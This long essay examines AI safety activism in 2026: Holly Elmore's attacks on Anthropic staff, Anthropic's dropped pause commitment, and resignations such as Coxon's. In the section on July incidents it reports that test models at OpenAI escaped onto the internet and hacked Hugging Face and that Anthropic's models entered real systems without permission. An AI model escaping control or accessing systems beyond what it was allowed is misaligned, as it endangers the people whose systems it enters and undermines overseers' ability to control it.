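Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic, his new employer, might itself cause the disaster. He thought no company had an adequate plan, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to build superintelligence yet. He supported a coordinated halt, but did not think Anthropic should stop alone, because some of its rivals would carry on anyway.

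One reader on the EA Forum found this incredible, since the essay read like a full justification for *not* taking the job, and thought Carlsmith knew deep down that taking it was wrong. At one point 16 users had disagreed with this comment and 3 had agreed, but users had also disagreed with Carlsmith's essay, by 6 to 3. Another reader suggested this was because people could reject both the decision and the critic's accusation that Carlsmith was making excuses for an immoral one. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the view that guessing at someone's motives puts off people who would otherwise agree.

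Readers of Carlsmith's essay on LessWrong pressed him about money. One asked why someone who might have to judge whether Claude was safe should own shares that would lose value if he decided it wasn't. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict. He planned to accept the shares for now and keep reconsidering that decision. He wanted the money partly to give away and partly for his own freedom, security and family.

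An Anthropic employee replied that they couldn't remember ever thinking about their shares when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. They said their friends, their status and their wish not to hurt people's feelings seemed to bias them much more. Another reader answered that people do not notice everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had good reason for doubt. By naming friends and status as biases, the employee conceded much of Elmore's view that safety researchers stay at Anthropic largely because they want to belong.

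### "Anthropic delenda est"

People often asked Elmore why she attacked Anthropic when other companies were worse. She answered in 2026 in *Anthropic delenda est*, whose title adapts the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed. She mainly argues that Anthropic makes the whole industry harder to oppose by presenting itself as the careful company. She adds that if campaigners attacked only its rivals and succeeded, they would have won the race for Anthropic.

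Dario Amodei had earlier told *TIME* that Anthropic was not claiming to be the good guys among bad ones, and that it wanted to pull the whole industry in a direction where everyone could be good. Elmore thinks this makes no difference, because nobody should build superintelligence without the public's consent and scientific agreement that it is safe.

Her case against the people who join is that respected recruits make the work look acceptable, the company then changes them, and shame can still get them to leave. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the first two could be true even if shaming people achieves nothing.

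### Recruits as endorsements

Elmore believes that Carlsmith's arrival reassured Anthropic's staff, because effective altruists loved him and his choice made theirs look right. She has no way of knowing what the staff felt, but one of his readers had a similar reaction, judging the move partly by who had made it. The reader wrote that Carlsmith seemed exceptionally thoughtful, altruistic and earnest, and that this made them feel good about his decision.

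Carlsmith had foreseen this, and wrote the essay partly to show how limited his endorsement was. That helps people who read it, but someone who hears only that a philosopher worried about extinction has joined Anthropic will probably think better of the company, even though Carlsmith wrote that it had no adequate plan.

As a remedy, Shapira said he would want any job at Anthropic to let him write on his public profile that he worked there but that somebody should stop the company. He thought nobody had ever negotiated such terms. Carlsmith had come fairly close, agreeing with Anthropic that he needed its approval only to write about his own work there and could otherwise write freely about AI if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. Carlsmith said that losing the time or freedom to write would be a strong reason to leave.

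His arrangement may be unusual. Mowshowitz reports that current employees of AI companies, especially Anthropic, seldom discuss extinction risk in public, mostly because of pressure from colleagues and sometimes because they lack permission. If so, the company benefits from their reputations while the public rarely hears their doubts. This step is the best supported of the three, although nobody has measured how much a recruit like Carlsmith changes what outsiders think.

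### What the company does to people

Elmore's main example of someone Anthropic has changed is Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researcher who had criticised Conjecture for its attacks. Elmore says he helped write the company's first safety policy and told her that conditional commitments were a better plan than a pause. A company making such a commitment promises to stop if it reaches a certain level of danger without the right safeguards. Anthropic later gave up its main commitment of this kind, and Hubinger still works there.

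That fits her theory, but it also fits the possibility that he still thinks he can do more good inside. People who join Anthropic already liked the company more than Elmore did, so a difference between their views and hers doesn't show that working there changed them. To find out, someone would have to ask recruits the same questions before they join and again a few years later. Carlsmith's essay would be a good basis for the first questionnaire, since he wrote down his views in detail two weeks before he started.

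Elmore found another example in mid-2026, when the US government restricted the release of Fable, an Anthropic model. She welcomed this as practice in stopping, and was amazed that safety researchers sided with the company. She blamed their fondness for Claude, which many of them used all day. But Shapira, who does not work for an AI company, also thought that Fable probably did more good than harm. He wanted to keep the benefits of existing models and stop before the really dangerous ones. Elmore compared this to surviving many rounds of Russian roulette and wanting another turn. Shapira's position shows that people can defend Anthropic without working there, though he too used Claude heavily.

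The best evidence for Elmore's worry is that the insiders are vague about when they would stop. When Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, a reader, Michael Dickens, asked what conditions would make that the right choice. Another reader quoted an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said that no particular level of capability would determine the choice. He said he would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask whether a pause would lead to regulation or only make people laugh at the company.

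This is a sensible thing to ask, but it leaves the decision to people who will by then have spent years at the company and own a lot of its shares. Thomson's officials made the same kind of judgement each time they put off objecting. Some staff did decide they could no longer stay, and resigned later in 2026.

### Whether shame works

Elmore has the least evidence for her last step. None of the people she discussed with Shapira is known to have left a job or turned one down because of her. Carlsmith went to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for the US government, joined OpenAI after she attacked him repeatedly. She said that calling Carlsmith a sellout struck a nerve and led to magazine articles, but getting attention doesn't show that she changed anyone's mind.

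She might still have influenced people who never said so publicly. A student who ignores a recruiter's email has no reason to announce it, and readers who see someone else called a sellout may accept the criticism without having to defend themselves. The experiments on minorities described earlier found more influence in private than in public. This only justifies looking for hidden effects, which a survey of people who turned down offers could do fairly cheaply.

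Elmore also tried to make staff leave now by getting them to imagine a future trial. She called the thought experiment "Holly's basilisk", after an older one in which a future superintelligence punishes people who did not help to build it. In hers, the world recognises the danger, halts AI in time and then prosecutes the people who built it, perhaps under a new law like the ones the Allies applied at Nuremberg. She told Shapira that she opposed vigilante justice, and that in practice prosecutors might offer to keep people out of prison in return for help.

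Shapira thought the idea was poorly thought out and preferred a law that punished only future conduct. By the autumn, in the notes to his later interview with her, he described his "increasing agreement" with the idea. She may have gradually persuaded him, or the summer's incidents may have changed his mind.

But the threat could easily backfire, because an employee who expects to go to prison after a pause has a strong personal reason to prevent one. This matters a lot if AI companies might one day support a halt, as Carlsmith hopes. An amnesty for people who leave before a certain date would give employees a better reason to go.

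She told effective altruists that they would change their minds only when a pause became popular. If she is right, she would do better to spend her time on the public than on them, and she has mostly done so. By mid-2026 she had moved from San Francisco to Washington, and PauseAI US was concentrating on helping voters talk to their representatives.

### Guesses about motive

Shapira finds it valuable when Elmore tells people that their work is wrong, but he thinks that telling the public what is going on in their heads is unfair and distracts from the moral point. If she made ten such guesses, he said, she would surely get one or two right, but some would be wrong, since two people can behave in the same way although one is insecure and the other is overconfident.

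When Ball joined OpenAI, for example, she suggested that he had really wanted to work at Anthropic. Shapira pointed out that she didn't know this. She answered that the AI industry depends on people being given the benefit of the doubt. People do lie about their motives, and a rule against discussing motives would protect those who lie.

Elmore has a point about some motives. It is reasonable to ask how owning shares in a company or being married to its president affects a person's judgement, and those facts can be checked, unlike a claim that someone secretly feels like a fraud. She also expects her targets to deny what she says, so a denial doesn't count against her claims. When she heard that Mowshowitz was upset by her criticism, she suggested that it had probably hurt because there was some truth in it. But people also get upset when they are falsely accused, so his reaction wasn't evidence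 either way.

Guessing at motives can also lead a critic to distort what someone said. In April 2026 Elmore posted a clip of Ball, wrote that he supported a "usurpation" of the government's power by AI companies, and called him a traitor. In the clip, Ball was choosing between two bad outcomes, and he chose West Coast technologists usurping the government's power over the government "sort of taking over the world". Shapira thought Ball might simply trust private institutions more than public ones. Elmore replied that nobody says "usurp" when they mean that. She did invite people to watch the clip, but her summary left out the government takeover he was trying to avoid.

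Shapira then asked why she had never criticised him. He uses Claude constantly, praises it on his show and owns shares in companies such as Google that profit from AI. She said such investments were morally corrupting, but that his show consisted of interviews and did not promote new models. When he asked whether she was going easy on him because they had known each other for years, she said it was possible. Her targets can dismiss her criticism as personal if they notice this kind of inconsistency.

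### People who already want a pause

The objection that Elmore attacks her own side is easiest to assess when her targets already agree with her policy. In one poll of EA Forum users, 13% wanted human-level AI never to be built, 26% wanted some kind of pause now, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event occurred or a threshold was reached. Only 5% wanted to speed up AI development at a safe American company. About 60% supported a halt of some kind, although the respondents may not be typical of the movement.

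Elmore's defenders replied that she was accusing these people of staying friends with staff at companies they believed might kill everyone, not of wanting faster AI. A poll about policy doesn't refute that. But she often addressed effective altruists as one group, and some of her readers had no friends at the companies and no say over who got grants.

In one exchange that went especially badly, a reader told her that angry posts pushed away people who were still making up their minds, and asked whether her donors had come from those posts or from her earlier, more substantial ones. She accused him of threatening not to care about the danger because she had made him uncomfortable. A mutual acquaintance then pointed out that the reader had worked with one of her staff on a project arguing for grassroots lobbying of Congress, and was the kind of person she might want to hire. The acquaintance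 asked her to consider that she was sometimes "shooting at the wrong targets".

Another reader disagreed, and thought her antagonism attracted people who cared about AI but were tired of the movement's manners and its reluctance to hear criticism of important organisations. Both readers may be right about different people. PauseAI US could learn more by asking new members and donors why they joined or donated.

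Her quarrel with Yudkowsky may have been more damaging, since he and MIRI want the same international treaty as PauseAI US. She says that in a private conversation, which only she has described, he compared her attacks on company employees to executing prisoners of war and said he was afraid of what she would do if she had power in his movement. She replied that she was only using words, from a distance, about something the employees were really doing. She also said that MIRI had never supported her organisation. When she sent it drafts of open letters, it would commonly reply two months later, well after the replies could be useful, that it disliked a word. If that is right, she lost a personal relationship and some hope of future help, but little actual support.

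Carlsmith is a less obvious case. He wrote that he supported the right kind of global halt, but he had not signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. When a reader asked why, he said he was unsure what kind of public support to require, had not had time to work it out and might still sign. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. Without speculating about his character, Elmore could fairly ask why someone who thinks the risk is above 10% had found time to write thousands of words about his new job but not to settle this.

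### A documented case against Anthropic

Late in 2025 another critic published a long post, addressed largely to Anthropic's staff, arguing that nobody should trust the company unless it changed how it was governed. The post was as hostile as Elmore's, but much of it consisted of quotations, dates and documents. The critic accused Anthropic's leaders of going back on assurances, lobbying against regulation they claimed to want and quietly weakening the company's safety policy.

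One charge was that Amodei had led early investors to believe that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. In a footnote to his essay, Carlsmith agreed that there was some evidence for this charge and said it would be bad if Anthropic had broken a promise. But Anthropic had at times held back models to its own real disadvantage, and he took this as a sign that it had sincerely intended to be cautious and later changed course.

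The post also covered SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. By the author's count, the final version fully met five of Anthropic's nine requests, partly met three and left one unmet, yet the company never formally supported it. Citing unnamed sources, the author also alleged that Anthropic had tried to kill the bill behind the scenes.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said that a New York bill could expose smaller companies to fines of millions of dollars. The post called this a lie. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, so Clark's warning was misleading. But it was a lie only if he knew it was false, and the post merely asserted that he would have known.

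That sentence was one of six that a reader listed after the author asked for examples of unfairness. The reader complained that it was hard to tell which claims the author had evidence for and which only seemed plausible to the author. Another of the six was the claim that Anthropic was now about as focused on selling products as OpenAI. The two companies might divide their staff, computing power and executives' time differently, but the author had not compared them on any of these. The reader would have preferred a few claims with solid proof, and thought the post mostly created a "miasma of distrust" without establishing that Anthropic had violated any clear standard.

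The reader admitted that this demand makes criticism harder, and that the community had usually trusted AI companies too much. A critic working alone may decide that a post is not worth writing if its claims take months to prove. Still, the reader was right about the sentences on the list. None of them concerned the changes to the safety policy, which anyone can check by comparing the dated public versions.

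Some of Elmore's factual claims fail the same kind of check. She told Shapira that Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, gave $500 million or $700 million to start Anthropic, but all the investors in its first round put in a total of $124 million. She also said that Anthropic makes people sign non-disparagement agreements, months after Carlsmith had written that it no longer used them or enforced the old ones. People in the movement have also criticised PauseAI US for a factual error in its description of a protest. Mistakes like these are easier to answer than her accusations of fraud, which the people accused have no way to disprove.

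### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Elmore's most serious checkable charge is that Anthropic has dropped its own safety commitments "TWICE because they wanted to violate them". These commitments were in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which set capability levels and the safeguards a model needed at each. Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Supporters such as Hubinger saw this as a way for the company to keep building without adding to the risk of catastrophe.

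In the 2023 version, Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below. According to the long post against the company, later versions left out both promises, and the list of changes never mentioned the first. In May 2025, a week before releasing the first model that needed stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed its security standard, which no longer had to stop theft by employees who could already use the systems that process the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Carlsmith had not studied these changes in detail and thought they might have been reasonable, but said they showed the limits of voluntary policies.

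A complete rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It promised instead to publish plans for improving safety and reports on the risks of its models.

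Elmore is therefore about half right. "Dropped" fairly describes what happened in 2026, but the earlier revisions removed some promises and kept the main one. Her claim about the reason partly matches Anthropic's own account, which is that it did not want to be bound to stop while its rivals carried on. But that is different from wanting to do something the policy already forbade, and she has not shown that Anthropic was about to break the policy.

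The company could also have foreseen its reason in 2023, when it already had competitors. The pledge was valuable to outsiders mainly because it seemed to apply even when stopping would be expensive. The long post had said a few months earlier that Anthropic used the policy more as a way of communicating than as a set of commitments it would keep when they became inconvenient. That prediction could have failed but came true, which is a good reason to take the rest of the post more seriously.

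Nobody can say that either style of criticism slowed the change. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a promise to lose the race would not have protected anyone. Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, published a piece that September called "You can't do safety from second place", which Shapira lists in the notes to *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026). Elmore answers that a company that really wanted everyone to stop would use its influence to ask governments to make them stop. She says that when she asked about a conditional pause, Anthropic told her that agreeing to one would be anti-competitive. Competition law may hinder a private deal between companies, but it doesn't prevent any of them from asking for a law.

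### The attack on Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. Transformer reported that he had posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public Discord server, an online chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence and intimidation.

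Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who criticises the AI safety movement, blamed PauseAI's rhetoric for the attack, according to Elmore. Elmore answered that the server belonged to PauseAI, which is separate from her own organisation, and that the man had never finished the steps to become a member. She said he had not called for violence there and that moderators had warned him about one bleak message. She thought he had commented only once or twice, but wasn't sure, and Transformer's figure of 34 messages suggests he was more active. Still, someone can post that many messages on an open forum without its organisers directing him or even knowing him.

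Elmore also thought Weiss-Blatt had been hoping to find a connection, which is another guess about a motive. Elmore, who had received frightening comments, made a better argument when she said that if a warning about AI can inspire violence, so can a false claim that a named campaigner is a violent revolutionary. The same reasoning applies to calling named AI employees traitors or future war criminals. There is no evidence that any of Elmore's posts led to an attack, and she says her organisation is strict about anything that hints at violence. But a stranger who wants someone to blame can target a named employee more easily than a company's policy, which is a reason to criticise the policy instead.

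## Resignations and staff organising at AI companies in 2026

Two researchers resigned from Anthropic with public warnings in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who ran a safety team, left in February, but his letter had no visible effect on the company. Jacob Coxon, who worked on a team that trained models, left in September. Within a week of his resignation, the heads of several AI companies had agreed that development should slow down.

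### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since early 2025 and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on why chatbots flatter their users. On 9 February, his last day, he posted a letter to his colleagues, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*. He wrote that the world was in peril, and not only from AI or bioweapons. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to act on one's values, in himself and at Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He hoped to write and perhaps take a degree in poetry.

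Sharma did not name any decision, product or manager. In a footnote he mentioned two more detailed internal documents, one about transparency and accountability inside the company, and said that confidentiality agreements stopped him from sharing them. According to Carlsmith, Anthropic no longer used non-disparagement agreements by then, but employees who are free to criticise a company may still have to keep the evidence secret.

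Reporters had to guess what he meant. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* linked his resignation to the company's work for the US military and its need to raise billions of dollars. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) applied his remark about pressure to the safety team, although he had written about the whole organisation. Others made fun of him for being vague. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* accused him of "extreme vagueposting", and Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, found his letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

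Sharma had not expected so much attention. Podcasts and news programmes invited him to speak, but he kept to a planned period of silence, so nobody could ask him for an example of a value giving way to pressure. Two weeks later, Anthropic's new safety policy took effect without the old promise to pause. Dropping the promise would have been an obvious example, but his letter does not mention it, and he may have had something else in mind.

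### The July incidents and the staff letter

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform researchers use to share AI models. About a week later, according to PBS, Anthropic announced that its own models had also got into real computer systems without permission. Two leading companies were now reporting that their AI had acted against their wishes, as people had warned for years that it might.

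Late that month, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing the most advanced work. An early version listed 1,171 names, and the total later passed 1,300.

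Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* pointed out that the signatories asked only for preparations, not for anyone to slow down yet, and did not spell out the danger of extinction, so people who disagreed about how bad things were could all sign. Mowshowitz would have gone further, but thought the letter was about as strong as it could be while still attracting those signatories.

The letter was unusual as dissent because company leaders signed it too, including Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies welcomed the letter, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Sam Altman said in a podcast the same week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Signing was therefore unlikely to get anyone into trouble. But John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works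 elsewhere, gave a good reason to sign anyway, saying the letter would help create common knowledge. An employee who privately thought AI was moving too fast now knew that many colleagues agreed, and that those colleagues knew this about each other.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. Most reports date his post to Tuesday 8 September, though one dates it a day earlier and another a day later. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

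He criticised OpenAI's staff for not really absorbing how much was at stake for civilisation. Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the danger but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would be as responsible. He later told a reporter that the Hugging Face attack had added to his worries. He described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped".

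Two of Anthropic's research leaders then agreed with much of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he himself put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

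Staff at other AI companies also spoke out. A New York Times report, republished by The Irish Times, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI who wanted companies to slow down and a Google DeepMind employee who feared that AI would kill everyone. Inside Anthropic, one employee wrote approvingly that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI said that people in the field had been scared of seeming too alarmist, and compared the week to a dam breaking. Leahy had co-founded Conjecture, which Hubinger once accused of harming the cause with its attacks.

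Hubinger was also Elmore's main example of someone Anthropic had changed. Hubinger's post doesn't settle whether it had, since he kept his job, but he was not too comfortable there to say publicly that his employer lacked a plan.

### Why Coxon had more effect than Sharma

Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic could confirm or deny his claim that staff there believed AI might kill everyone and were building it anyway. Nobody could check Sharma's remark about pressure, because he had not said what the pressure was or what anyone had given up.

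The endorsements also removed the easiest way to dismiss him. A company can suggest that someone who quits is bitter or badly informed, but it can hardly say that about the head of its alignment research. Nolan treats this as the main difference from earlier resignations, including those at OpenAI in 2024. Hubinger and Marks might not have posted in February, before any model had broken into a real company and before the staff letter existed. Marks cited the break-ins in his thread.

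Coxon also kept speaking publicly, while Sharma stopped. Journalists had another reason to cover Anthropic in September, because it was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion.

Some explanations fit less well. Sharma led a team, so seniority doesn't explain the difference. Giving up money probably doesn't explain much of it either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that Coxon had left two months before any of his shares would have become his, which made him more believable, but his post already had over 115 million views by then. (X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people was smaller, and many of them may have disagreed with him.)

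There were only two resignations, and they differed in at least five ways, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most. The timing was probably important, because Coxon's basic message was not new. Carlsmith had written much the same when he joined Anthropic. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad. The warning had interested specialists for years, and it became world news after a summer in which AI models hacked companies.

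### What the companies did

The table lists the main events from July to December. Several of the later dates come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post about Anthropic.

| Date (2026) | Event | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Staff publish their letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorse it | AI research may soon be automated |
| By early September | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and tests | Their models' unauthorised actions |
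| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a model more powerful than any it has released | None reported |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | Both companies are acting irresponsibly |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | AI is advancing too fast for safety work |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | None reported |
| 26 October | Anthropic tells investors that it has delayed training a new model | Protection against theft |
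| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading | None reported |
| 30 November | Amodei announces that the delay is at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
| 1 December | Shaya Zarkesh updates his public letter to Anthropic's staff | Anthropic distrusts its rivals too much |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. Altman had already told his employees that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. According to the news agency ANI, he also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

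In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

The clearest sacrifice came in the autumn. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's second essay, which says that Anthropic had moved its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. A reader pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work, and Shaya Zarkesh, who had recently left the company, gave it credit for that.

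Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, even a short pause of six weeks risked nearly half of it. In February the company had dropped its promise to pause, but it later slowed down a little voluntarily.

Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check any of this. Only the company knew when it had planned to start, and it will decide when its security is good enough. It released several new products during the same months, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway. Tech Trenches still believed that Anthropic had postponed something, because the company had mentioned the delay in its filing to investors, where a false statement could get it into legal trouble.

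### How much of this the dissenters caused

Coxon certainly prompted some of his colleagues' statements. Hubinger and Marks were responding to him directly, and The New York Times reported that other workers had followed his example. It is much harder to show that he changed what any company did.

Texas Public Radio reported that Coxon's claims prompted Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown. The timing is consistent with this, as Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's post. But Amodei had signed the staff letter in July, and Altman had already said much the same thing. Amodei wrote that two things had changed his mind, the first being how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. His explanation isn't conclusive either, because a chief executive has reasons not to credit an employee who has just called his company irresponsible. Coxon's post probably influenced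 the timing of Amodei's essay more than his views. A draft from before 8 September would show that Amodei had begun the essay without Coxon's influence, and such documents sometimes become public through lawsuits years later.

The summer pauses cannot have been a response to Coxon, since they came first. Nolan reports that the companies paused partly because researchers were increasingly concerned, but the companies also had break-ins to investigate and would probably have stopped some tests even if no employee had been concerned. OpenAI's decision to start a larger training run on 28 August shows that the staff letter had not stopped the race.

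Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the autumn delay and that Anthropic had chosen it to hold itself to a higher standard. This could be true even if employees had been demanding such a standard for months. Six people told The New York Times that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause. If that pressure worked, dissenters inside the company deserve most of the credit, and the public may never learn their names.

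Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, got a direct answer to his criticism of Anthropic in October. The company had shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden much of state AI law. After someone leaked the draft, Calvin listed reasons to doubt what Anthropic stood for. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, these included deals for $500 billion of computing power, the end of the promise to pause, and a letter to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic had said that its models' break-ins came from a faulty test setup and were not evidence of misaligned goals, a claim it later withdrew.

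Amodei replied publicly and at length, with his own list of decisions that had been costly for Anthropic, such as holding back its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz disagreed with parts of the reply but was delighted that Amodei had written it. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that Amodei, in his second essay a few weeks later, opposed any broad overriding of state law. Calvin and others may have persuaded him, or he may never have considered the leaked draft broad. Still, this is one of the few cases in 2026 in which a company's leader addressed an ally's specific complaint and then took a public position closer to the critic's.

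Politicians also responded to the warnings from AI staff. Representative Ro Khanna described them as a wake-up call for Congress, and senators as different as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations. Elmore noticed the same change when she visited congressional offices. But the Hugging Face attack gave legislators a separate reason to investigate, and calling for an inquiry is much easier than passing a law.

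### Employees who stayed

Some employees wanted to change their companies without leaving. On 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It had begun as an informal project to get "stronger safeguards" and to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin told people considering quitting that they could also ask "how to use your leverage in staying". In Hirschman's terms, the coalition is an attempt to organise voice. The New York Times did not report how many members the coalition had or anything it had won.

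In 2018, Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google eventually decided not to renew the contract. In April 2026, more than 600 employees asked the company to refuse classified military work, as Andrias describes in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*. DeepMind staff in Britain also decided to form a union, partly because of military contracts. Andrias admits that unions remain rare in this kind of work. In the United States, only 1.3% of workers in professional and technical services belong to one.

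Google could give up Project Maven, a single contract, and remain profitable. An AI company that slowed its main research might lose customers and investors to a rival, so its managers have much more reason to refuse such a demand from staff. Employees who own shares would also lose money if that demand were met. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, which gave executives and staff a reason to avoid anything that might frighten investors.

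Companies could solve part of this problem by slowing down together, but two people told The New York Times that executives feared breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. This may be partly why the July signatories addressed the US government. A government can set the same limit for every company it regulates, and companies that obey it are not making an illegal agreement. Executives also worry about Chinese companies, which an American rule would not bind. The signatories asked for an international effort, but that will take longer.

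If only Anthropic's staff forced their employer to slow down, they might hand the lead to OpenAI. A coalition of employees across companies could reduce that risk by making the same demand everywhere. It would need many members who are willing to act. OpenAI's staff overruled their board in November 2023 by threatening to leave, but nearly all of them agreed, and their shares would be worth more if they won. They disagree about safety, and many would lose money if the company slowed down.

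### The costs

Coxon gave up his shares, which nobody has publicly valued. He also lost any say in how Anthropic trains its models, although he evidently thought he had little.

By late November the disagreement inside the companies had become public. According to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, more than two dozen people told Axios that researchers and executives were divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Some researchers wanted to pause training, and several workers doubted that their managers took safety seriously. It is unclear how much of this division the public warnings caused. Employees had been complaining privately before Coxon posted, and a company that overrules worried staff will have a rift whether or not reporters hear of it. But an argument in the press can make employees less willing to speak frankly to their managers,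 and managers less willing to listen.

The movement's opponents also stepped up their attacks. Texas Public Radio reported that the Trump administration had been criticising effective altruism since Coxon's resignation. One Defense Department post that month began "Americanism, not effective altruism". The department had already clashed with Anthropic, so it had a reason to criticise the movement before Coxon resigned.

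Others had objected to Anthropic before AI safety became front-page news in September. Hindustan Times' July article *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* describes software founders who were angry that the company had launched products that competed with its own partners. Some researchers disliked its warnings about models that anyone can download and modify. A Columbia University dean said the company scared the public and could then use that fear to get regulations it wanted.

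Some of the people spreading such arguments have money at stake. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded a political fund that supports candidates friendly to AI and campaigns against those who want regulation. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the industry's chips, has argued against a slowdown. The Defense Department also criticised effective altruists in its post. None of this shows that anyone coordinated the September attacks or paid to spread them, and people may dislike Anthropic for their own reasons.

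Opponents were still repeating the charges in December. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Amodei wants regulation that would rely on auditors and institutes run by his friends, relatives and investors. Elmore and other critics inside the movement have complained about the same ties, but they want stricter limits on companies, while Hot Air uses the ties to discredit the limits Amodei proposes. Criticising allies publicly does risk helping opponents make this kind of argument. But the ties were already public, and keeping quiet would have left the movement's opponents as the only people discussing them. Hot Air also exaggerates when it describes the AI safety industry as a creation of Amodei and his associates, since Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence some twenty years before Anthropic existed.

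### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a team that built tools for its researchers. He quit around the same time as Coxon, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Over the next three months he talked to hundreds of people outside the company, including employees of its competitors. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) is dated 26 November and was updated on 1 December, the day after Amodei's second essay.

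Zarkesh thinks Anthropic hires altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, and he credits the company with real sacrifices, including the six-week delay. He does not accuse anyone of greed, but argues that the good intentions are part of the problem. If Anthropic's staff believe they will handle powerful AI better than anyone else, they have an altruistic reason to stay ahead. Any safety measure that might lose them the lead then looks harmful, and they need a very strong reason to adopt it. Zarkesh says this helps explain how a company that once doubted whether it should do AI capabilities research at all came to push towards AI that improves itself.

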